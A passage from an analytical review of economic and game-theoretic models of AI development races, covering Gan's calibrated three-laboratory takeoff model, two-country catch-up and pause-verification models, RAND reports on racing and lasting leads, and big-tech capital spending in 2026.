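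The distance between the limits depends on how the firms compete. In one example, they compete for shares of a prize, and the limits are about 1.9 and 3.5 years of development, so competition can extend the race by up to about 80 percent. In another, the firms sell the same product and use technology to lower their costs. The limits are 0.51 and 0.59, so competition adds 15 percent at most. If AGI lay beyond the upper limit, neither firm would ever build it.

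If firms are slow to learn of each other's decisions, both may keep going until a catastrophe happens, because a firm that stops first loses ground and remains in danger until its rival notices. This doesn't happen if firms detect each other's decisions very quickly and each knows that the other is rational.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm fears its rival might never stop, whatever happens. Faster detection can now make the firm less willing to stop on an agreed date, because it loses little by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. In their example, firms that put the odds of a rational rival at only 0.09 to 1 can still stop together when detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. They cannot when it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units. Below about 0.56 they can again, because a firm that stops first no longer has to wait long for the other to follow.

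These results help explain why Armstrong and colleagues found that information was dangerous. Their teams learn one another's skill and then make a single choice, so they can use the information only to judge how hard they have to compete. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond, which gives each firm a reason to keep to a slowdown. Public benchmark scores mostly show a developer's skill, but sustaining a slowdown would require evidence about what the developer is currently training.

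### Growing compute

The models of AI competition above all hold the firms' resources or their top speed fixed, but the leading developers' compute has been growing three- or fourfold a year. This growth matters a great deal for how much firms lose by waiting. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, if both firms pause for a year and then race, they reach every later level of capability a year late.

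Suppose instead that compute quadruples every year, even during a pause, and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. Top speed then doubles each year. If AGI is three years away at full speed, pausing for the first year delays it by only two months, while pausing for the third year delays it by seven. Unused chips build up during a pause, forming a compute overhang that lets developers advance quickly when they resume. A firm that secretly resumed early would also gain ground faster than if top speed were constant, so its rivals would have less time to detect it.

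But a pause could also slow compute growth, because companies would earn less or see less use for new data centres. If the slowdown lasted, it could delay AGI by years, as in the growth model of Whitfill and colleagues. A truce's effect on timelines therefore depends heavily on whether it produces an overhang or a smaller stock of chips, and none of these models covers that question.

They also leave out AI's contribution to its own development, which would make secret racing more tempting, and copying between rivals, which would make it less tempting. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that safety research continues at the same speed whatever the firms do. That is doubtful if safety researchers need the newest models, or if a racing firm takes chips away from them.

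The cutoffs also depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, especially the hazard. If two firms agreed on everything else but one put the hazard at 0.5 percent a month and the other at 3 percent, one would race while the other wanted to slow down. Gan goes further than these models by putting numbers on a race between three laboratories.

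## A calibrated model of three racing laboratories

Gan's model combines growing compute, AI that helps with its own development, and rivalry among laboratories. It covers only the takeoff period, from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). If AGI means the Automated Coder, the model has no bearing on when AGI arrives. If AGI means TED-AI, the model covers the last part of the wait but does not include any time that rivalry saves or wastes before the Automated Coder.

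### From research share to arrival date

Each laboratory's capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. It rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

Here *K* is the laboratory's compute, *x* is its research share, and ε is the elasticity, which Gan assumes is one half. φ(*F*) is the productivity of research when researchers can use a model of capability *F*. Gan assumes that this productivity rises tenfold over the takeoff period and that compute doubles every six months.

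At full speed, a laboratory puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. It reaches TED-AI in 18 months. Its compute grows eightfold in that time, so by the end it progresses about 28 times as fast as at the start (10 × √8). The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

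With these values, a laboratory with a constant research share *x* arrives after *T* months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50%/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

The 12 appears because compute growth alone doubles the pace every 12 months.

If a laboratory halves its research share to 25 percent, the square root is 1.41 and the last bracket is 1.83, so the right side is 3.59. Twelve times the base-2 logarithm of 3.59 is 22.1 months, so the delay is only 4.1 months.

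The delay is short because the laboratory keeps adding chips while it works more slowly. At month 22 it has about 60 percent more compute than at month 18. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that the same cut would delay arrival by 7.5 months if compute did not grow. With growth, even cutting the research share by three-quarters delays arrival by only 8.6 months.

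Most of the delay also comes early. Under the same formula, a laboratory that halves its research share reaches the midpoint of the capability scale 3.7 months late and loses only another 0.4 months after that. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, criticises constant limits on research compute for this reason. It favours gaining the extra time near the end, when the danger is greater and AI is better able to help with safety research.

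### What a laboratory gains and loses by waiting

Laboratories in the model have a reason to wait because safety research makes later development less dangerous. A year of safety research at the usual 5 percent of compute removes about 64 percent of the hazard at every later level of capability. Part of the hazard comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows, and the rest comes from having a dangerous model in use. But waiting increases the hazard from use, because a slower laboratory spends more months at each level.

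The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the hazard over the takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent probability corresponds to an *H* of 1.39. Gan defines the value of a month as how much one more month of delay lowers *H*, and counts a reduction of 0.01 as 1 percent. At a research share of 50 percent, an extra month brings safety knowledge worth 10.8 percent and added exposure of 2.6 percent, for a net value of about 8.3 percent before rounding.

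Whether a laboratory thinks that is enough depends on how much of the benefit it receives. Suppose three laboratories are level and one considers arriving a month later. Its own research causes a third of the industry's hazard, so it can remove only a third of what the whole industry would remove by waiting together. Against that, it has two costs:

- Its payoff comes a month later. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, this costs it 0.25 percent.
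- It is less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership, which Gan assumes is half of the industry's final value. (The laboratories split the other half equally.) Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08. Arriving a month late lowers its chance of winning from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which costs it 2.5 percent of its expected payoff.

The laboratory therefore waits only if a third of the value of a month is at least 2.75 percent, which means that the full value has to be at least 8.25 percent. Gan calls this minimum the racing hurdle. In symbols, it is

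N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is the sensitivity of the contest to a head start (0.075 a month) and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value.

If a common rule delays all three laboratories together, each one's chance of winning stays the same and the industry gets the full reduction in hazard. Another month of delay is then worthwhile if its value exceeds 0.25 percent, the loss from discounting. When the laboratories race, the threshold is 8.25 percent, 33 times as high. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the increase, and the hazard that a laboratory imposes on its rivals but does not count itself accounts for the other 0.5.

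### Dates with and without a common rule

A laboratory keeps slowing down until the value of another month of delay falls to the laboratory's hurdle. In Gan's results, the common rule sets one research share for all the laboratories, chosen to maximise their combined payoff.

| Case | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
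| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

With three laboratories, TED-AI arrives 51 months earlier under racing than under the common rule. Adding a fourth raises the racing hurdle to 10.6 percent, because each laboratory can take the prize from one more rival and counts a smaller fraction of the hazard. The laboratories then put everything except the fixed 5 percent for safety into capability research, leaving nothing for customers.

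Each added laboratory brings its own full set of chips, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study the fragmentation of a fixed supply. If four laboratories shared the chips of three and still put 95 percent of them into research, the arrival formula would give 16.1 months. For five laboratories, it would give 17.3 months. Dividing the chips would cancel much of the speed gained by adding laboratories, although the laboratories might also choose different research shares.

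The speed-up from a fourth laboratory also depends on how Gan models hazard. For the main results, Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't change with the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory instead adds its own hazard, the hurdle is 7.5 percent with two laboratories, 8.3 percent with three and 8.0 percent with four, so a fourth would make each of them race slightly less hard. Total risk still rises in Gan's calculations because more laboratories generate it.

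### Publishing everything at once

If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none of them would have a reason to race. Any discovery would help all three equally, so a laboratory that did more research would bring AGI forward for everyone and still have a one in three chance of the prize. It would also raise the danger from its rivals' systems along with its own. Each laboratory would weigh the extra hazard from the industry against the industry's gain from finishing earlier, and would slow to the pace of the common rule.

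Removing only the contest has a smaller effect. If a lottery decided which laboratory won the prize but research stayed secret, each laboratory would still ignore two-thirds of the hazard, and the takeoff would last 55 months instead of 69. Full publication also addresses the hazard that laboratories ignore.

The earlier examples in which sharing speeds up progress don't contradict this, because they hold each laboratory's effort fixed. In Gan's model, laboratories adjust their effort, and they do far less research when sharing leaves them nothing to gain over one another. The model also averages their contributions instead of adding them, but this doesn't affect the arrival date, because if contributions were added, each laboratory would do a third as much research.

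Real publication would work less well. A laboratory that publishes after a delay keeps a head start during the delay, and one that keeps some research private can still use it to get ahead. Foreign developers could use the published findings without joining the arrangement. Publishing how much compute goes to safety would not help in the same way, because it gives rivals no discoveries.

The AI Futures Project proposes a narrower use of the same incentive. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25 percent eventually, on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. Regulators would not need to judge which experiments were really about safety, because a company that used this compute to improve its models would fund the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors. But strict publication rules could make the safety research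 less useful, because companies would be reluctant to run experiments on secret production code.

### When one laboratory slows down

One laboratory's restraint delays the first TED-AI very little. If only one laboratory adopts the common rule's 0.06 percent share, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The arrival formula then puts the first TED-AI at about 20 months instead of 18. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

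The rivals slow down somewhat because each now has only one serious competitor to take the prize from, which lowers their hurdle to about 7.5 percent. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up in response to slight restraint. A voluntary promise by all three to follow the common rule would not last either, since at that pace another month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent and each laboratory would gain by breaking its promise.

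More safety research can make TED-AI arrive sooner. If every laboratory in Gan's model must spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the racing laboratories put all the rest into capability research. That shortens the takeoff from 18 months to about 15.8, while the probability of catastrophe falls to 54 percent. Gan therefore argues that the safety audits in the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race.

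This prediction depends on laboratories caring only about their position at the end. In the model, they earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, so they lose nothing by cutting customers off. Real companies need customers' money to buy chips, and would probably stop well short of 75 or 95 percent.

### Inputs, fitted values and results

The 18-month takeoff is an input taken from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters offered it "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Gan cites forecasts by the same group with medians from 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) slowed the modelled takeoff somewhat by allowing for the time needed to train new models. The model behind it leaves out AI's help in making better hardware, which would shorten the longest takeoffs.

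Gan also chose the 50 percent research share in advance, then worked out how sensitive the contest had to be for three laboratories to pick it. The 7.5 points attributed to the contest are therefore what remains of the hurdle after its other parts are counted, and are not based on data about how much customers reward an early arrival.

The fitted contest seems plausible. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, and a laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time. But the dates depend heavily on the 2.5 multiplier. If it were only 1.6, the racing laboratories would put 8 percent of their compute into research and take 29.4 months. If it were 6, they would take 14.6 months.

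Gan's companion paper compares some of the inputs with Anthropic's accounts. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2026, and in one week safety research used about 6 percent of its research compute. The assumed split is therefore plausible. Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, but Gan calls this a fast case.

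The 69-month result needs the most caution. A common research share of 0.06 percent is close to a complete halt. If OpenAI had followed the rule at the end of 2025, it would have kept about 1,000 of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents for capability research. Gan assumes that the speed of progress scales with the square root of research compute, so a laboratory with this little would still progress at about one twenty-ninth of full speed. Nobody has tested that relationship for a reduction nearly this large, and a laboratory might need far more than 1,000 chips to train a frontier model at all.

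The result also requires compute to keep doubling every six months for 69 months, a total increase of about 2,900-fold, while the laboratories do almost no capability research. Investors might not pay for that. If compute stopped growing and the laboratories kept capability research at 0.06 percent, the takeoff would last more than 40 years. This figure shows how strongly the length of the takeoff depends on compute growth in the model. It is not a forecast, because the laboratories would presumably choose a higher share if compute stopped growing.

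Gan allows only constant research shares, so the common rule puts nearly all its delay at the beginning. The laboratories spend about 64 of the rule's 69 months on the first half of the capability scale and under five on the second. This makes sense if, as Gan assumes, a month of safety research is equally productive at any level of capability, because waiting is least dangerous when models are weak. If stronger AI makes safety research much more productive, the laboratories would want more of the delay to come later.

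### How much the danger matters

The 75 percent probability of catastrophe is a judgment from the same AI Futures Project example. Gan repeats the calculations with 25 percent and refits the contest so that racing laboratories still choose a 50 percent research share. Applying the arrival formula to the resulting shares gives these takeoff lengths:

| Case | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
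|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 18 months |
| Contest remains, but each laboratory counts all of its own hazard | 37 months | 37 months |
| No contest, but each laboratory counts a third of its own hazard | 55 months | 33 months |
| Common rule | 69 months | 48 months |

With the lower risk, racing brings TED-AI forward by 30 months instead of 51. The contest also accounts for less of the difference, because laboratories have less reason to slow down even when they gain nothing from being faster.

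The probability of catastrophe is lower under the common rule than under racing, and the share of this fall that Gan attributes to removing the contest depends on which change comes first. With 75 percent risk, removing the contest first accounts for 91 percent of the fall. If each laboratory first counts all the hazard it causes, removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent. The average of the two is 65 percent. The order matters because risk falls fastest in the early months of delay, so the first change accounts for most of the fall.

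The order of removal matters less for dates. The contest accounts for 37 of the 51 months if Gan removes it first and about 32 if Gan removes it second. With 25 percent risk, it accounts for roughly 15 or 12 of the 30 months, which is a little under half of the speed-up on average.

If the full-speed risk is lower still, below about 12 percent, discounting and the uncounted hazard make the laboratories put more than half of their compute into research even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, according to Gan, although they don't ask specifically about a takeoff at full speed. Someone who accepts those figures should expect racing even if companies gained nothing extra from being first.

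The results depend even more on whether waiting makes AI safer. If the laboratories learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models, so racing laboratories would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. Gan sets the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent.

But the AI Futures Project gave the 40 percent figure for a system of risk limits with outside assessors. Companies under that system would also monitor their models more closely, use safer designs and withdraw models that misbehaved. Gan attributes the whole reduction to extra time, which probably makes delay look more useful than that source implies.

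### Conclusions that hold up under other inputs

The large gap between racing and a common rule doesn't depend much on the assumption that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months. Gan varies that length from 9 to 36 months while keeping the contest as sensitive as in the main case. Racing laboratories take between 7 and 39 months, and laboratories under a common rule take between 63 and 84. The gap is always between 45 and 56 months. Gan keeps the same judgments about danger and growth in compute throughout these tests, so they are weaker evidence than the narrow range suggests.

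When Gan instead refits the strength of the contest to the 50 percent share each time, the method fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each month spent at a given level is more dangerous and waiting is less attractive. No contest strength then makes 50 percent an equilibrium. This is a problem with the fitting method and does not mean that rivalry has stopped mattering. If the contest keeps its original strength, laboratories race at the maximum share when the takeoff is short.

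The direction of the main result is more certain than any of its dates. As long as waiting lowers the danger, and lowers it more when research is faster, three rivals that choose separately will move faster than they would under a common rule. The result on publication follows from the algebra and doesn't depend on the fitted numbers, but it assumes that publication is immediate and complete. If only one laboratory holds back, it achieves only 27 to 30 percent of the common rule's reduction in risk at each of the three research shares that Gan tries. The 69-month figure, the effect of adding a fourth laboratory and the exact share attributed to the contest could all change with reasonable alternative inputs.

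Gan may also overstate how hard it is to avoid a race, because each laboratory in the model chooses one research share and keeps it. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to one another, which helps them keep to a slowdown. Gan's baseline implies an average hazard of about 2.3 percent a month over the first 15 months, and a much higher one over the last three. At 2.3 percent a month, and with the profit growth rates from the earlier example, firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could end up either racing or pacing. The comparison is rough because the two models treat danger and profits differently, but it suggests that three laboratories able to respond to one another might be able to avoid the 18-month race.

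Even a binding agreement among them might give them much less than 51 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. The 12-month limit in Gan's results reflects that constraint. With that limit, the laboratories reach TED-AI in 30 months under the best common rule, with a 47 percent probability of catastrophe.

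## Models of a race between two countries

A government can impose a speed limit on all its own companies, but no authority can impose one on rival governments. Countries are also less evenly matched than the laboratories in Gan's model of domestic rivalry, which all had the same compute. The country that is behind learns from the one ahead, so its progress depends partly on its rival's. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds such a follower to the takeoff model.

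### Catching a leader that stops

The leader's capability, *F*, follows the same equation as a single laboratory's. The follower's capability, F_B, rises at the rate

dF_B/dt = a × 2^(t/12) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B),

where *t* is in months. The first term is the follower's own research. It doubles every year as compute grows, and rises further as better models make research more productive. At the same date and level of capability, it is 13 percent as fast as the leader's research at full speed. The second term is diffusion. Each month the follower closes a fraction δ of the gap by learning from the leader, 10.6 percent in the main case. This term shrinks as the gap closes, and disappears if the follower draws level.

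At the start, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion. If the leader stopped, the follower would take 12 months to catch up. It would take only about six if diffusion stayed that strong, but the follower has less to copy as it gets closer and has to cover the last stretch almost entirely with its own slow research.

A simplified version, in which the follower's own research has a constant speed, gives a formula for the catch-up time:

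*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ,

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. If diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress, *u* is about 3.9, and a δ of 13.3 percent gives 12 months. The follower closes 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest. In the full model the follower's research speeds up during the chase, so a δ of 10.6 percent is enough.

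A follower with the leader's compute and no diffusion would need only 4.4 months to cover the ground that the leader covered in the previous six. This is because both countries now have more chips than the leader had then, and the follower's research does not slow down as it catches up.

Gan derived the 81 percent figure by working out how much diffusion would make two AI Futures Project estimates both true: a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. The AI Futures Project put the lag at four to eight months, which in the simplified version implies a diffusion share from 94 percent down to 58 percent. The main case also implies that the follower's own research achieves no more than the leader could with 1.7 percent of its compute. That would be a remarkably weak programme for a country only six months behind, so the 12-month estimate may overstate the leader's advantage.

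### How the leader's speed affects the follower

Because of diffusion, a leader that races also speeds up its rival. If the leader in the simplified version permanently doubles its speed, the gap widens, which gives the follower more to copy, and the follower accelerates until it too has doubled its speed. About half of this adjustment happens within five months. The leader's advantage, measured in time, grows only from 6.0 to 6.8 months.

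However, the gap in capability more than doubles, so if the leader later stopped, the follower would take 17 months to catch up instead of 12. Racing can therefore allow a longer pause later, if the leader does pause. A leader that halves its speed eventually halves the follower's speed too, but it could then stop for only 6.8 months before losing its lead.

When AGI first arrives can therefore depend heavily on the leader, even when a determined rival is close behind. If the leader stopped for good at the Automated Coder, the follower in the main case would catch up after a year and then have nobody to copy. It would reach TED-AI about 48 months after the leader stopped, by Gan's equations, whereas the leader would have needed 18 months. A follower with the leader's compute would get there in about 20 months, so the halt would delay TED-AI by less than two months. How long a unilateral halt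 delays AGI depends mostly on how much research the follower can do for itself.

A leading country can slow down a great deal without being overtaken. In the main case, it stays ahead indefinitely if it puts at least 0.86 percent of its compute into capability research. At 0.85 percent, its takeoff lasts 47 months, and the follower catches up just as the leader completes it. The common rule for three American laboratories set a share of 0.06 percent, at which the follower would pull ahead after about 14 months, so a country with a racing rival could not take the 69-month takeoff without losing its lead.

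Gan finds that the leader does better with a share of 2.5 percent, which gives a takeoff of about 38 months. In the model, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader, and a longer takeoff gives its programme more time to cause a catastrophe. With a 2.5 percent share, the global probability of catastrophe is 57 percent, compared with 80 percent if both countries race. Both figures assume that the first country to reach TED-AI ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening against it. Without that assumption, the figures rise to 83 and 99 percent, respectively.

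A foreign rival also makes it riskier to save most of the extra time for the end of the takeoff, as the AI Futures Project prefers. In Gan's model, a monthly limit on risk slows the leader mostly at that stage. This lowers the danger from the leader's own systems but raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because the follower keeps racing and catches up while both countries have highly capable systems.

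A leader can also try to slow diffusion. If better security halved the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, the catch-up time would rise from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip restrictions might do, would raise it only to 13.3 months.

### The choice to accelerate

Gan takes the follower's behaviour as given. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), examines when two countries would choose to race. In the model, each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at a faster one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build it first, and first place is worth more than second. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to win. If either accelerates, both suffer the same loss, which represents dangers such as loss of control, misuse and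 war.

Suppose that first place is worth 10 and second place 2, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. The higher chance is worth 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. If the shared cost is 1, each country does better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries accelerate and expect 5, although they would have expected 6 if both had kept to the baseline.

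If the shared cost is 3, neither country gains by being the first to accelerate. Restraint by both is stable, but so is a race, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 3 by accelerating too and only 1.4 by holding back. Each country therefore needs good evidence that the other is holding back.

A second version of the model repeats the choice until AGI arrives, with a fixed chance of arrival in each round. In the example with a shared cost of 1, accelerating has a net benefit of 0.6. If AGI has a 1 percent chance of arriving in each round and countries stick to the pace they choose, restraint is stable when a country earns at least 0.006 more per round before AGI arrives by keeping to the baseline pace than by accelerating alone. At 20 percent, the difference must be at least 0.15. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when countries expect AGI soon. The threat of retaliation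 can help, but only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated.

In the model, accelerating changes who wins and how dangerous AGI is, but not the chance that somebody builds it in a given round. The model therefore cannot show how much sooner a race would produce AGI. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the countries are identical and agree about the risks, which poorly describes the United States and China.

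Another doubtful assumption is that a second racer adds no danger. Under this assumption, a country whose rival is accelerating gains no safety by holding back. If a second racer made catastrophe much more likely, the country might do better to hold back. If copying the winner were cheap enough to make finishing second better than finishing first, neither country would want to pay to be first.

### Why a mutual pause becomes harder to enforce

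Gan models two countries that can check on each other and asks how long an agreement between them could last. Under the agreement, both stop capability research at the Automated Coder milestone but continue safety research and keep adding chips. The visible gap between them stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more compute, so it can close that gap faster.

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to secretly catch up with the leader. This falls to 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would therefore detect secret work begun at the start of the pause before the follower caught up, but would be too slow if the work began a year later.

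A pause also delays AGI by less than its own length because of the compute overhang. After a 36-month pause in capability research, the leader would reach TED-AI in under four months, at month 39.6, which is less than 22 months later than without the pause.

Gan assigns each outcome a value to find out when cooperation would break down. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond in time, but 1.0 if the rival does, because both then return to racing.

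Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent, because its expected payoff (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2) is then about 2.5, the same as the payoff from cooperating. If the time available to respond halves, inspectors have to find violations at twice the rate to keep the same chance of catching one in time. Faster detection costs more, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. In the main example, the cost of monitoring reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the time to respond has fallen to 6.9 months.

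Cooperation lasts until month 25.5 if the countries also agree to do the same safety research and can verify it. This makes compliance safer and so more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring instead extends cooperation to month 31.8. The model has nothing to say about later dates, because the 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up. Doubling the cost prevents an agreement from the start. So does giving the follower much more research capacity of its own, as the table shows for the standard monitoring cost:

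| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months | Month 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months | Month 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| 71%, no diffusion | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months | Never |
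| 100%, no diffusion | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months | Never |

All these dates depend on assumed payoffs. Gan states that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and on strategic control. The payoffs also assume a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries comply and 40 percent if both race, which is much lower than the takeoff model's figures. With the takeoff model's figures, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart its own programme. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, cooperation is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

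The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the main case, a leader that did not respond to a secret advance for the full 36 months would still reach TED-AI first, because its research is so much faster. Cheating benefits a country only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a country that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but one that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

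### What rivals know about each other

Monitoring AI would probably be intrusive. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors would therefore need access to both military and economic secrets. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so a government that feared exposing its secrets might refuse an agreement that would be acceptable in the model.

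Information can be useful even without an agreement, though it can also make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the safety race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, so a country's lead makes it more likely to win but does not guarantee that it will.

Publishing both countries' capabilities makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. Overall, it is safer than letting each country know only its own capability, unless a small lead greatly affects who wins. In the main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, publishing becomes the riskier option when a performance lead of 0.1 gives more than a 65 percent chance of victory.

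This qualifies the earlier result that openness is dangerous, because that result relied on the assumption that the best performer always wins. It also suggests that disclosure is safer early in a race, when nobody knows which approach will work, than near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this with the development of the atomic bomb. American physicists only began concealing their findings on nuclear fission around 1940, when success seemed more likely.

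False beliefs about a rival can also speed up a race. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built up its own force quickly. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

Like the original, the model leaves out time and gives each country a single choice, so it covers neither arrival dates nor agreements.

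In her contribution to the volume with Vaynman and Volpe, political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable, because governments would spend less time guessing what their rivals can do. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed itself is the danger, since it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being transparent as well as fast, and competitors have good reasons to keep secrets.

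### When an early lead lasts

Countries race harder when first place is worth much more than second, and that depends on whether the winner can keep its lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND report, models two economies after one gains a temporary head start in AGI. The economies differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have.

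These gaps can reinforce one another. Better AI spreads through the economy faster, wider use teaches developers how to improve it, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying and catch-up investment narrow the gaps. For example, suppose the gaps in quality and use would each close by about 20 percent a year on their own, and hardware is plentiful. The lead grows if the effect of use on quality, multiplied by the effect of quality on use, exceeds 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. It also grows if better AI directly helps the leader improve its AI faster than copying closes the gap.

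Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The gap between the leader and the follower kept widening in about 80 percent of them. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In 96 percent of these runs, the technology lead was self-reinforcing.

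The 80 percent figure is weak evidence about the real world because it largely depends on the ranges assumed for the model's inputs. The rate at which a technology lead grows or shrinks by itself ranges from −30 to +50 percent a year, with every value equally likely. This assumption makes the lead self-reinforcing in about five out of eight runs, and the gap widens in all of them. The follower catches up in somewhat more than half of the other runs.

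The length of the head start made little difference to whether the gap eventually closed. With fast investment, lengthening it from three to 24 months raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 46 to 62 percent, but the share in which the follower caught up stayed at about 20 percent. The model's equations are linear, so only the strength of the feedback determines whether a lead grows or fades. If that is roughly right, a few extra months of head start cannot turn a fading lead into a lasting one.

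A widening gap does not have to be permanent either. In cases without self-reinforcing technology, strong restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware prevented a 100-fold gap 93 percent of the time, even when they began after the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. With self-reinforcing technology, the same restrictions did so only 12 percent of the time. The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and never escapes control, and it does not predict when AGI will arrive.

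Diffusion is much faster in Gan's model than in any of these simulations. If the leader stopped advancing, diffusion alone would halve the gap in 6.5 months in Gan's main case, compared with about 2.3 years at the fastest rate Sytsma considers. The comparison is rough, because the two models measure capability differently and Sytsma's rate also includes the leader's ability to build on its own technology. But if Gan's rate is closer to the truth, early leads last less often than the simulations suggest, and countries have less to gain from racing.

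## Observations of the industry: spending, use of compute and the spread of ideas

All these models depend on assumptions about how much rivalry adds to spending, how developers divide their chips and how quickly others copy their ideas. The industry's record provides some evidence on each, though the evidence is good on how much companies spend and poor on why.

### Why companies spend so much

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, mostly in data centres and their equipment. That was 84 percent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their planned capital spending for the whole year at $720 to $740 billion, nearly three times what they spent in 2024, and thinks annual spending will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027.

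Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 he called AI perhaps "the most competitive industry in history" and warned that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones race ahead (Open Magazine, *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout*). He was arguing for lighter regulation at the time, so he had a reason to stress the threat from rivals.

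Other executives mostly talk about customers. Amazon's Andy Jassy expects the company's cloud business to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's latest results. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, defended building early: "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). Data centres take years to build, so a company with no competitors could make the same argument.

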